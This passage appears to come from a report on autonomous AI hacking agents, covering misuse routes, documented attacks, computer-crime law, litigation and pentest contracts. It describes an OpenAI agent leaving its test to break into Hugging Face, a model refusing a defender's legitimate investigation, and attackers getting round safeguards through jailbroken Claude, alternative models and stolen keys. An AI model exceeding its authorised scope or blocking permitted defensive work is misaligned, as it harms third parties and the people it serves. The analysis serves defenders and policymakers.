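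Metasploit was of limited use to beginners, though, because they were stuck when a ready-made exploit failed. An agent reads the error and tries something else. For deliberate misuse, the important change is therefore that a wide range of people can now use a tool that isn't limited to preset actions.

The argument also applies more to an agent that someone downloads and runs at home than to a paid service. A paid service restores a few of the limits by requiring an account, a means of payment and some proof of control over the target, while a downloaded agent requires none of these.

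### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Happe and colleagues conclude that attackers gain in the short term, but that in the long run the same technology may bring security testing to organizations that could never afford it. The opposing argument is that defenders gain more, and already do. A system's owner can test the whole system continuously, with access to the source code, starting before release. An attacker works from outside and has to avoid getting caught. Fixing a flaw also stops every attacker from exploiting it.

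The best evidence that this capability helps defenders comes from Firefox. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in the browser in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, and credited Anthropic's Mythos Preview with much of the increase. Attackers can no longer use those flaws against an up-to-date copy of the browser.

Many of the weaknesses that attacking agents exploit are also easy to find. In November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the country's first attacks with AI agents. According to the NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, such agents use default or easily guessed passwords and flaws that are already public. The agency recommends regular penetration tests, among other measures, and a routine test should catch both problems. The NCSC's director said that agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw (quoted in Constantin,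 2026, *Swiss cyber chief*).

That is true but not very reassuring, because defenders don't know about all the flaws in their systems. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that criminals' agents spent a day failing to break into a medical imaging application, then exploited a previously unknown flaw. The NCSC also wants organizations to install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours, which a small company won't manage if its only IT person is on holiday.

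Costs favor the attacker too. In October, researchers estimated that one campaign that broke into the websites of more than 100 companies cost about $5,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026). That is less than $50 a company, while AWS's example of a single test costs $1,200. The two sums buy different things, but the difference favors the attacker, who can abandon any target that resists, while a defender pays to have the whole system examined.

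Fixing vulnerabilities takes longer than finding them. The maintainers of cURL, a networking tool on billions of devices, first had to deal with worthless AI-written vulnerability reports. The share of valid reports fell from a long-term 15% to 5% in 2025, and the project stopped paying rewards in early 2026. The reports have since improved so much that the maintainers spend hours a day on good ones. Better reports eventually make software safer, but only after someone writes and releases each fix and users install it.

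Researchers disagree about how visible the attacks are. Trend Micro, a security company, found that one agent-run attack left almost none of the reusable traces, such as known malicious files, that defenders normally share and block. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's analysts found such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces. Both findings can be right, because a victim that watches its own network has a good chance of noticing the attack but may have little to pass on that would help the next victim.

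Safeguards on AI models can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate. Happe and colleagues note that Opus refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its maker's supervision.

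Nobody can count the break-ins that testing prevented, so the dispute can't be settled conclusively. The defenders' best results come from a software maker with a capable security team, while many of the known attacks hit shops and neglected servers. Continuous testing helps organizations that can fix flaws within days of finding them. Happe and colleagues are probably right about the short term for the many organizations that can't.

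### Five routes to misuse

A criminal who wants an autonomous hacking agent can get the benefit of one in several ways:

- False identity: a criminal buys a hacking service under an invented or borrowed name.
- Customer misuse: a genuine customer, under its own name, aims the agent at a system it has no right to test.
- Account misuse: an outsider with a stolen login, or a dishonest employee with a real one, uses an honest company's account.
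- Vendor breach: an intruder breaks into the platform vendor and takes the credentials and unrepaired findings it holds.
- Self-built agent: an attacker avoids the market and joins an open-source harness to an open-weight model, or to a hosted model with weak safeguards.

The list leaves out agents that stray from their scope without anyone intending it, which is an accident rather than misuse.

The routes look different to the vendor. If a criminal invents a company and orders a test of the lamp shop, the vendor has a false name on file, and checking names might expose it. If a real rival of the lamp company orders the same test, the name is genuine, but the rival is not authorized to test the shop. A dishonest employee of the lamp company may not need an unauthorized target, because he can run an ordinary test of the company's own shop, read how to reach other shoppers' orders, and sell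 the information.

An intruder who breaches a vendor doesn't need to run an agent because the customer's agent has already found the flaws. The lamp company's file would contain two working shopper logins and a proven way to read other people's addresses, which would work until the company fixed the flaw. The vendor holds a file like this for each of its customers, who may number in the thousands.

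Some human testers have already exposed this kind of information by accident. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes how the security company NorForge searched for control panels of Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents toward a goal. Besides criminals' panels, NorForge found a considerable number that seemed to belong to legitimate testers and that anyone on the internet could open. Such panels can show the targets, the weaknesses the agents have found, and passwords and keys. An intruder at a vendor would want the same information.

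Attackers who build their own agent don't go through a hacking service, so no service has a customer record of them. Happe and colleagues point out that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Models that run on affordable hardware are usually weaker than the best hosted ones, although recent research has brought small models close to them on some hacking tasks. An attacker without the hardware can rent a model from a company that refuses fewer requests.

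### Documented attacks

Nearly all the known cases involve self-built agents. In or before June 2026, hackers broke into the network of Thailand's Ministry of Finance and ran an AI agent there. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* identifies it as Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, running in a mode that executes commands without human approval. The agent explored the network, searched files and looked for ways to gain more privileges. The researchers who uncovered the operation found no sign that data had left the ministry, and they don't know how the hackers first got in. Several clues suggested that the operators spoke Chinese, but the researchers didn't name a group.

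Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research arm, describes an attacker who connected Hermes to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary of what may be the same campaign, adds that Western AI platforms had refused the hacking tasks. If so, the refusals worked as designed, but the attacker was able to use another model.

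Criminals have also started using tools that were published for security testers. Researchers warned about two of these, HexStrike AI and Villager, in 2025, but the cases from autumn 2026 are better documented. NorForge judged more than 20 open Cairn panels to be probably malicious. One group, working in Chinese, had 14 panels and more than 1,100 attack projects, mostly against organizations in the United States, Japan and Australia. It seemed to want lasting access to online shops and payment systems.

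Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) identified Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins among the victims of one Chinese-speaking Cairn user. NorForge's researcher said the agents did almost all the work. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that attackers used Cairn against at least 19 organizations and got access or data at 10 of them.

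Withdrawing such a tool does little once people have copied it. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought the open-source testing platform CyberStrikeAI in September 2026 and ended the public version two months later because criminals were using it. *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that users had by then made more than 1,300 copies on the code-sharing site GitHub, and that independent copies are still available. The project's page had included an instruction to test only systems that users owned or had explicit permission to test. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, traced one campaign in which attackers used the tool against schools and other educational organizations in Africa and Latin America, going from initial access to control of the whole network.

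The Swiss attackers also used agents of this type. The NCSC's director counted five confirmed cases by November 26, four of them successful break-ins. Three of the five targets ran critical infrastructure, and two of those three attacks succeeded, but none caused a major outage. The four-in-five rate probably overstates how often attempts succeed, because an organization is more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed probe.

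JadePuffer is harder to assign to a route. The security company Sysdig gave that name to the operator behind what it considers the first documented ransomware attack run by an AI agent from start to finish. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, describes how the agent entered through a neglected server on the internet, reached a separate production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and left a ransom note. When a login failed, the agent had a working fix 31 seconds later. But it never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying.

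None of the techniques was new. Sysdig could not see how the operator had set up the agent. The operator most likely built their own agent, since a commercial service with a check on destructive commands should have stopped the deletions. This is an inference, and nobody has published which model or harness JadePuffer used.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 fits the same route only loosely. The attackers built their own agent rather than using a hacking service, but they built it on Anthropic's Claude, which has safeguards and runs on servers where Anthropic can monitor it. Anthropic could not have monitored a downloaded model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators* reports that Anthropic noticed the activity during routine monitoring and that investigators attributed it to a Chinese state-backed group. Anthropic said the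 group breached no US federal systems, though several attempts in other regions partly succeeded.

Criminals now sell such combinations to one another. In the first half of 2026, ZeroFox, which monitors criminal forums, saw a busy trade in stolen AI credentials but no packaged kits for agent-run attacks. Then, on July 21, *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that a Russian-speaking actor called Trim had built a commercial attack tool on Claude models whose safeguards had been bypassed. In October, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a hacking tool on criminal forums that runs on stolen API keys, the credentials with which a program uses a paid model. These keys are stolen from a model maker's customers. This resembles account misuse, but no platform vendor is involved and none could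 detect it.

### Paid platforms and the absence of reports

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly traced a criminal's attack to a legitimate paid hacking service such as those of XBOW, AWS or Horizon3.ai. Trim's commercial tool came from a criminal seller, and attackers used the free version of CyberStrikeAI, which belonged to a real security company. In the nearest case, the London startup CodeWall itself ran the agents that got into a McKinsey database.

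How much this absence proves depends partly on how the known cases came to light.

| Case | Route | How others found out |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand's finance ministry | Self-built agent | Attackers left their server open |
| Hermes with DeepSeek | Self-built agent | The agent exposed its own files |
| Cairn campaigns found by NorForge | Self-built agent | Attackers left control panels open |
| Swiss cases | Self-built agent | Victims reported them |
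| JadePuffer | Unknown, probably self-built agent | Sysdig captured the agent's commands |
| 2025 espionage campaign | Self-built agent on a guarded model | Anthropic monitored its own service |

Half of these discoveries depended on attackers, or their agent, leaving something open on the internet. NorForge saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the Cairn panels and assumes that such groups know how to secure their panels. Misuse of a paid platform would leave no panel for a researcher to find, because the vendor would hold the records. A vendor that caught a customer attacking a stranger would also have a commercial reason to close the account quietly.

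The lack of reported purchases under a false identity is fairly believable, because a criminal who can download Cairn for free has little reason to give payment details to a company that logs every command. That could change if paid services become much better than the free tools, or if the free tools lose access to good models.

The lack of reported cases is much weaker evidence against customer misuse and account misuse. An attack on a rival from a genuine account may look like a test aimed at the wrong target by mistake, and the victim may take the traffic for an authorized test or never notice it. A dishonest employee who reads a report on his own company leaves only an ordinary login record. After a vendor breach, a criminal who uses a stolen finding looks like any other intruder, and the victim may never connect the attack with the test it paid for.

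## When a machine-run attack is lawful

In a paid test of the lamp shop, an agent can send the same commands as a criminal's agent. Under American, British and European computer-crime laws, the legal difference depends mainly on whether someone with the power to allow the access did so, and on what the person responsible knew or intended. Legislators wrote these laws for people operating computers themselves. In August 2026, a US appeals court deciding who was responsible for an AI agent's visits to a website found "little to no existing caselaw" to guide it, as McCarthy reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

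### What the statutes punish

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. The provision that fits most break-ins applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope Of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021). Reading one shopper's address counts as obtaining information, and the act covers almost any computer connected to the internet.

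A separate provision makes it an offense to knowingly send a command and intentionally cause damage without authorization, even for someone who had permission to be on the machine. A customer's permission to look for flaws in a database therefore doesn't cover deleting it.

The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held, six to three, that a Georgia police sergeant did not commit a federal hacking offense when he used his valid login to look up a license plate for money. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, a person exceeds authorized access by entering a computer with permission and then obtaining information from areas that are off-limits to him, such as files, folders or databases. He does not exceed it by having a bad reason to look at information he may otherwise see. Justice Barrett called this "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", as quoted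 in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*.

ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* notes that the court left open whether a gate has to be technical, such as a password check, or can be a rule in a contract or policy. The law is therefore unsettled for the lamp shop's flaw, because someone who changes the order number has no check to bypass. A New Jersey jury convicted Andrew Auernheimer in 2012 over a program that stepped through ID numbers in much the same way and collected iPad owners' email addresses from AT&T. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, so it never decided whether the access was unauthorized. The question does not matter for a paid test, because the owner has given permission.

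The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers more conduct but requires more knowledge on the part of the accused. Under section 1, a person commits an offense by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorized and the person knows it, even if the attempt fails. Access is unauthorized when the person is not entitled to control access of that kind and has no consent from anyone who is. Section 3 covers unauthorized acts done with intent to impair a computer or with recklessness about whether they will impair it. It also requires the person to know that the act is unauthorized, and its maximum sentence is ten years, compared with two under section 1.

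British courts also look beyond what a login technically allows. In *Allison* (1999), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered the case of an American Express employee who was supposed to look only at the customer accounts assigned to her. She opened others and passed on the details for use in fraud. The judges held that permission to see some accounts did not extend to others of the same kind.

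The EU's Directive 2013/40 binds member states, so prosecutors rely on the national laws that implement it. Article 3 requires states to punish intentional access "without right" to an information system where the person infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Access to a shop's system that has no check on order numbers may again fall outside this minimum, though a country can go further. The preamble excludes people who don't know their access is unauthorized, and it gives a person assigned by a company to test its security as an example of someone acting without criminal intent. It also rules out criminal liability based only on a breach of a website's terms of service.

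| Law | Conduct | When permission is missing | Mental state |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA, information offense | Accessing a computer and obtaining information | No authorization, or entry into an area that is off-limits | Intentional access |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Causing a computer to perform any function in order to get access to programs or data | No consent from anyone entitled to control that kind of access | Intent to get access and knowledge that it is unauthorized |
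| Directive 2013/40, Article 3 | Accessing a system by infringing a security measure | The owner or another right holder has not authorized it, or national law does not permit it | Intent |

None of these offenses has an exception for good motives. An uninvited tester who breaks in to help the owner can meet every condition in the table.

### An agent that strays to a payment provider

Suppose the lamp company authorizes a test of shop.example, and the agent follows the checkout link to a server run by Stripe. Loading the payment page is harmless, because Stripe built it for the shop's visitors. But the agent may treat the server as one more target, send it attack text, and get back another shop's payment records.

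Stripe has not consented to the attack. The lamp company can let a tester look at its own payment records in its Stripe account, but neither it nor the company that sells the agent can give permission to attack the server that stores them.

It is harder to say who accessed the server. The agent cannot commit the offense, since these laws apply to people and companies. That leaves the engineer who started the test, the vendor whose machines sent the traffic, and perhaps the model maker whose model wrote the command. Happe and colleagues describe moral responsibility for agents as spread over users, model providers, the people who build harnesses, and others, but a criminal court can convict only a particular person or company that did the act with the required state of mind.

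Under British law, the act required for the offence is easy to establish. The engineer caused a computer to perform a function by pressing the start button, and a prosecutor could say much the same about the vendor. American law uses the word "accesses", which leaves more room for argument.

The bigger obstacle to prosecuting the engineer is her mental state. She meant to test the shop and may not have known that the agent had reached Stripe. Section 1 of the British act requires that the access she *intended* was unauthorized, and she intended an authorized test. The EU preamble supports the same conclusion. In the United States, a prosecutor would have to show that she intentionally accessed Stripe's computer, when she had only started a test of the shop. On these facts, she is not clearly guilty under any of the three laws.

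The vendor's position is similar as long as no employee was watching. But the agent may have recorded in its log that the server belongs to Stripe. Courts ordinarily treat a company as knowing what its responsible employees know, but a model is not an employee, and it is unsettled whether a court would treat the model's output as the company's knowledge.

This protection doesn't cover a customer who tells an agent to attack a rival, even if the model picks the commands. He is in the same position as Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student who in 1988 released a program that copied itself across the early internet. Morris meant to demonstrate weak security, but the program spread faster than he had planned and crashed computers at universities and military sites. An appeals court upheld his CFAA conviction in 1991. Under the version of the act then in force, prosecutors had to prove that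 he intended unauthorized access, but not that he intended the damage. Although Morris didn't choose each machine, he intended his program to enter strangers' computers.

An innocent mistake can also become an offense while the agent is still running. If Stripe's security staff call the lamp company and the engineer lets the test continue, she does so knowing whose server it is and that Stripe objects. Deliberately not looking is a poor defense, because American courts can treat a person as knowing a fact if he believed it was very likely and took steps to avoid confirming it.

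In Britain, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act also makes it an offense to supply a program "believing that it is likely to be used" to commit a computer offense. A vendor that sells to thousands of honest companies doesn't believe this about its customers in general, but it might believe it about one customer after several victims complain. The EU directive's rule on tools is narrower. It applies only if the program was made mainly for such crimes and the supplier intends somebody to use it for one.

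Stripe might have a civil claim even if no crime took place. It could allege negligence, for example, if the vendor had no working way to keep the agent from attacking systems other than its assigned target. A private claim under the CFAA would raise the same questions about access and authorization, and Stripe would normally also have to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

### Who can consent on a shared or rented system

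The statutes require consent from whoever has the right to control access, which is often not the company named on the website. The same problem arose in a test of physical security in 2019, when Iowa's court administration hired the company Coalfire to test its security, including the locks on court buildings. Police arrested two of Coalfire's testers inside the Dallas County courthouse, because the county owned the building and its sheriff didn't accept that the state could authorize a break-in. The testers had written permission, but from a body that may not have had the power to give it. Prosecutors charged them under burglary and trespass law rather than computer law, and dropped the charges in early 2020.

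On a rented cloud server, the lamp company controls its application, its data and usually the operating system, so it can let an agent attack them. The cloud provider controls the physical machine, the network and the software that separates one customer from another, and only the provider can authorize attacks on those. Large providers publish standing permission so that customers don't have to ask each time. Amazon's cloud policy, for instance, lets customers test many services without prior approval but restricts attacks that flood a system with traffic.

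In shared hosting, several businesses use the same server. A lamp company can consent to a test of its own site and files, but an agent that gains control of the whole server can also read the files of a florist that has not consented. The hosting firm could authorize a test of the server, but its contracts may forbid it to expose the florist's data. For a test that might go that far, the safe course is to get the hosting firm's agreement and have the agent stop before it opens other customers' files.

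The customer has the least authority to permit an attack when a supplier runs the software. If the lamp company rents a ready-made shop by subscription, it owns neither the code nor the server, and it may control little more than its settings and staff accounts. An attack on the login page is an attack on the supplier's product, which thousands of other shops may use. Wiz's test of the members-only community raises the same issue.

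A domain check is weak evidence of authorization. A business that rents its online shop from a supplier can often place a file on the site or change the record that links its web address to the supplier's server. Either would show a vendor that the business controls the address, but not that it may authorize an attack on the supplier's server.

The person who gives consent also needs authority within the company. An engineer may have the password to the vendor's console but no power to approve a test of the payroll system. If she exceeds her authority, the tester's honest belief that she had it can affect whether the tester had the knowledge required for an offence in Britain or the intent required in the EU. That belief is less certain to protect a vendor that accepts a ticked box and asks nothing further.

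### A user's permission against the owner's refusal

A shopper can log in to his own account at an online lamp shop. If he lets an AI agent log in for him and the shop's owner objects, it is not obvious whether the shopper's decision or the owner's counts.

For several years, the leading American ruling favored the system's owner. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered a company that entered Facebook accounts with the users' permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Facebook could revoke the company's access even though users had shared their credentials. The company broke the CFAA by continuing after it received a cease-and-desist letter.

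Amazon brought a similar claim against the AI company Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself and that its visits broke Amazon's terms of service. On March 9, 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop this access while the case continued. The judge found that Amazon had probably not authorized it and that the users' permission made no difference, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

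The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on August 4. It reasoned that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, that "whoever" means a person, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as McCarthy quotes the opinion. The shopper was the person using the tool, so Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under California's hacking statute failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using agents. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

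According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, because the assistant worked through the browser on the shopper's own computer. This mattered a great deal in the case. The digital rights group EFF had urged the court to view the assistant's access this way and called the result right both legally and technically.

The ruling did not establish that a user's permission is enough. The court decided that Perplexity was not the one accessing the site, so it did not need to decide whether the access was authorized. The law firm ZwillGen lists authorization among the open questions, along with whether a developer could control an agent closely enough to be the one accessing the site. *Power Ventures* remains good law because the judges distinguished it instead of overruling it. They also said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate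 its users through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, the law professor on whose blog McCarthy wrote, points out that this leaves the users' own legal exposure unclear. He also expects courts to look closely at how much a software provider helps its users, with no clear line at which the provider becomes the legally relevant actor.

A commercial hacking service has a weaker claim to the same protection. A hosted service such as AWS's sends its attacks from the vendor's machines, and its agent makes many more decisions on its own than a shopping assistant does. Cooley warns that greater autonomy or direct contact between servers could still make a provider liable. Vendors should not take the ruling to mean that only their customers ever access a target.

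A shopper's permission would not make it lawful for an agent to hack the lamp shop. His permission covers at most the use of his own account. He has no power to let the agent into anyone else's, whether the court regards him or the agent as the one accessing the site.

No court has yet given a final judgment on Amazon's claims, since the August ruling concerned only whether Amazon was likely to win. On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports, and on September 10 the court again refused to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court that relies more on contract law than on hacking law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a claim that evidence from servers contradicts, as Constantin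 reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). If the evidence shows that Perplexity's own machines were more involved than the judges believed, it could undermine the basis of the August ruling.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In a real case in July 2026, an agent left its test and broke into Hugging Face, which had not consented. According to KQED, OpenAI had told its models to hack but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. It would therefore be hard to prove that OpenAI had the mental state a hacking charge requires, for the same reasons as in the Stripe example.

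California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used other laws to sue the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The suit is civil, so it can't lead to a prison sentence, and it has two legal bases.

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court agrees that this was misleading, the state does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant for an agent to enter Hugging Face.

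The other basis is public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. Lawyers usually associate it with hazards such as pollution, but here the alleged hazard is developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta alleges that OpenAI did this knowingly, as Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), and he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Under this theory, the state focuses on what OpenAI knew about its safeguards before the test, rather than what anyone knew during the attack.

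That is a more natural way to think about fault for an autonomous system, but it is untested as a basis for public nuisance. The state has to connect one company's laboratory practices, and an attack on one other company, to a danger shared by the public. A single stray request from a commercial test of the lamp shop would be a much weaker case. The deception claim carries over more easily, because a vendor that advertises an agent as unable to leave its scope, when its own records show the agent has done so, could face a similar claim after far less dramatic incidents.

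OpenAI has so far defended itself in public statements. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published since July and to its stronger safeguards. The objection to being singled out does little to answer a claim that OpenAI misled people about its own practices. The reports and safeguards may matter more to what a judge orders than to whether OpenAI broke the law.

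Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and abate the alleged nuisance. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total could be trivial or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. The suit followed an investigation that Bonta announced in September, and a group of state attorneys general had already pressed OpenAI by letter about the break-in on August 4 (Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026)). As of early December, the case is at the complaint stage and its allegations are unproven.

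### Protection for good-faith research

Some researchers look for flaws in systems whose owners have not hired them. In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw. The work must be designed to avoid harm, and the results must be used mainly to improve the security of that kind of product or its users. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet about it does not qualify.

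The policy doesn't mention autonomous agents, and its definition doesn't require a person to type the commands. A researcher who gives an agent a narrow task, limits its speed and watches it could plausibly satisfy the policy. A researcher who releases an agent on the internet overnight with instructions to find something interesting would struggle to show that he designed the work to avoid harm. It isn't settled how much supervision is enough. A lot of risk also remains because the policy guides only federal prosecutors. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop the system's owner from suing, and the department can change it without asking Congress.

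Bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, offer firmer legal protection. Many contain a safe harbor, a promise that the company treats research within its rules as authorized and will not take legal action over it. This is the owner's advance consent to anyone who follows the rules, so it works under all three computer-crime laws. HackerOne publishes a standard version for its customers to adopt, which includes a warning that they cannot authorize research on other people's infrastructure. Even a perfectly worded safe harbor from the lamp shop would therefore leave Stripe free to complain.

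An agent has to follow each program's rules, which may forbid automated scanning, limit the rate of requests or exclude parts of the site. The staff review that HackerOne required of XBOW happens after the agent has attacked the system, so it cannot supply permission that was missing at the time. If an agent breaks a program's rule against automated tools, the owner may say that it never authorized the access. Whether the violation is a crime under American law depends partly on whether a written rule can make access unauthorized, which *Van Buren* left open.

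Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no defense for research in the public interest, and security companies have campaigned for one for years. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was working on a statutory defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within certain safeguards. How far it covers autonomous agents will depend on those safeguards, particularly on whether a person must judge each step to be necessary. Until the defense is in force, a British researcher needs the owner's consent, perhaps through a published disclosure policy, or has to hope that prosecutors decide that prosecuting would not be in the public interest.

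Belgium and Portugal protect some security researchers by law rather than only by promise. Since 2023, Belgian law has protected people who look for flaws without the owner's permission if they have no intent to harm, do only what is necessary and proportionate, and report promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity center. They need the center's agreement before they publish. Portugal added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025. The exemption doesn't cover denial-of-service attacks, phishing, password theft, or deliberately altering or deleting data, and researchers must delete any data they obtained no later than ten days after the flaw is fixed.

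Under both laws, legality does not depend on whether a person or a program does the searching, but the conditions are hard for an agent to meet. A person can prove the lamp shop's flaw by opening one stranger's order, then stop. An agent told to show the greatest possible impact may go on to download every order in the database, which is more than the proof requires. It may also find a password and try it on another company's server, which the researcher would need a separate legal basis to access.

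## What the contract has to settle

The owner's consent can make a test lawful, but the parties still have to decide how aggressively the agent may test, whom to call outside working hours and who pays if a server goes down. Human testing firms usually settle these questions in four documents. The master agreement sets the legal terms for the whole relationship, such as confidentiality and liability. A statement of work sets the targets, dates and price for one job. The authorization letter is a signed permission that testers can show to anyone who challenges them, and the rules of engagement set the practical limits.

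A company that buys an autonomous test online may not see any of these by name. It accepts standard terms, signs an order form and fills in a settings page, and a ticked box may replace the authorization letter. The contract still has to settle the same questions, plus a few new ones that arise because a machine does the work.

### What a machine-run test adds to each document

The master agreement has to cover changes of model. A consultancy's client can object to an unfamiliar tester, but an agent's model can change overnight and make the agent far more capable. Standard terms offer little help. Under XBOW's *Terms and Conditions*, undated but online in May 2026, the company may modify the service at any time and need only make reasonable efforts to warn customers of major changes. Horizon3.ai promises in its *Terms of Service and License Agreement* (2026), dated February 1, that updates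 will not materially reduce what the service can do. That protects the customer from a weaker agent, but a stronger one is the greater danger to a live network. A customer could ask for notice before a new model runs on production systems, and for a first run on a copy. Because XBOW picks a model for each task, a list of approved models would work better there than a notice at every switch.

The statement of work needs to say when permission to attack ends. A human engagement ends when the testers finish, but XBOW's enterprise product runs continuously as the customer's applications change, according to its AWS Marketplace listing. Horizon3.ai's subscriptions renew for a year at a time unless someone gives 30 days' notice. Permission to attack shouldn't renew with the subscription, because the lamp company may have since sold a domain or moved its shop to another host. The statement of work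 can make permission expire after, say, 90 days unless a named person confirms the target list again.

The contract also needs a rule for systems that the agent discovers. Pentera's *Surface* agreement, undated but online in November 2026, contains two opposite rules. In the main product, the software lists systems that seem to belong to the customer, and the customer confirms or rejects each one. The customer must also approve any exploitation before it starts. With Pentera Apps, Pentera verifies nothing. By submitting a target, the customer confirms that it owns, or has permission to test, everything accessible through that target, and it is liable for any additional systems the software finds.

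Requiring an engineer to approve each new target is much safer when a new system might have a different owner. But an agent can find hundreds of pages that the engineer's team didn't know about, and approving every one would be tedious. A workable clause could let the agent test new pages on an approved server but require confirmation before it attacks a new server.

When an agent carries out the attack, no tester is there to show an authorization letter, and people who notice the attack see only internet addresses and log entries. The letter should let them match that traffic to a permission by listing the vendor, the attack's source addresses, the target systems, the first and last day, and a phone number that somebody answers. If a host or supplier owns part of the target, its consent should be attached to the letter.

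A general instruction such as "avoid disruption" isn't enough for an agent, so the customer has to specify beforehand, in the rules of engagement, which actions are allowed, which need approval and which are forbidden. In the lamp shop, the agent might be free to read one record to prove a flaw and to create its own test accounts. It would need approval to use a password it had found or to move to another machine, and it could never delete data or change a real order. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Best Practices to Achieve the Benefits of Agentic AI in Pentesting* (2026) recommends requiring human approval for ambiguous and high-risk actions, and for anything the agent does after it breaks in.

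According to AWS's security guidance as of August 2026, customers could not schedule a test, and most runs took less than 16 hours. If the lamp company's engineer starts one at 6 p.m., it could still be running at 10 the next morning, when shoppers are back. To confine testing to the night, she has to set a time limit or stop the run herself.

The rules of engagement also need to name someone on each side who can stop a run at any hour, and give a phone number for outsiders whose systems come under attack. Vendors' standard terms let them suspend the service, but mostly for their own safety. Horizon3.ai and XBOW can suspend it over threats to their own systems or other customers, or over illegal use. AWS can also suspend a customer whose use poses a security risk to any third party. None of these terms requires the vendor to stop the agent. A customer who wants that requirement should have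 the vendor agree to stop the agent within minutes of a credible complaint, even if the customer's contact doesn't answer.

### The published terms of four vendors

Published terms are a starting point, since XBOW lets an order form override its standard terms and Pentera's existing agreements with a customer take priority over its online ones. A large buyer may therefore have negotiated better terms than the table shows, while a small one probably gets roughly what is listed. The AWS column combines the company's security guidance with its customer agreement, which was updated on June 1 (AWS, 2026). An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a legal claim.

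| | AWS | Horizon3.ai | Pentera Surface | XBOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's authority to order the test | Customer is responsible for permission to test every system the test may affect | Customer warrants that it can authorize tests of the assets it defines | Customer warrants that it owns the targets or has all consents, and will keep them | No express warranty; customer is responsible for lawful use |
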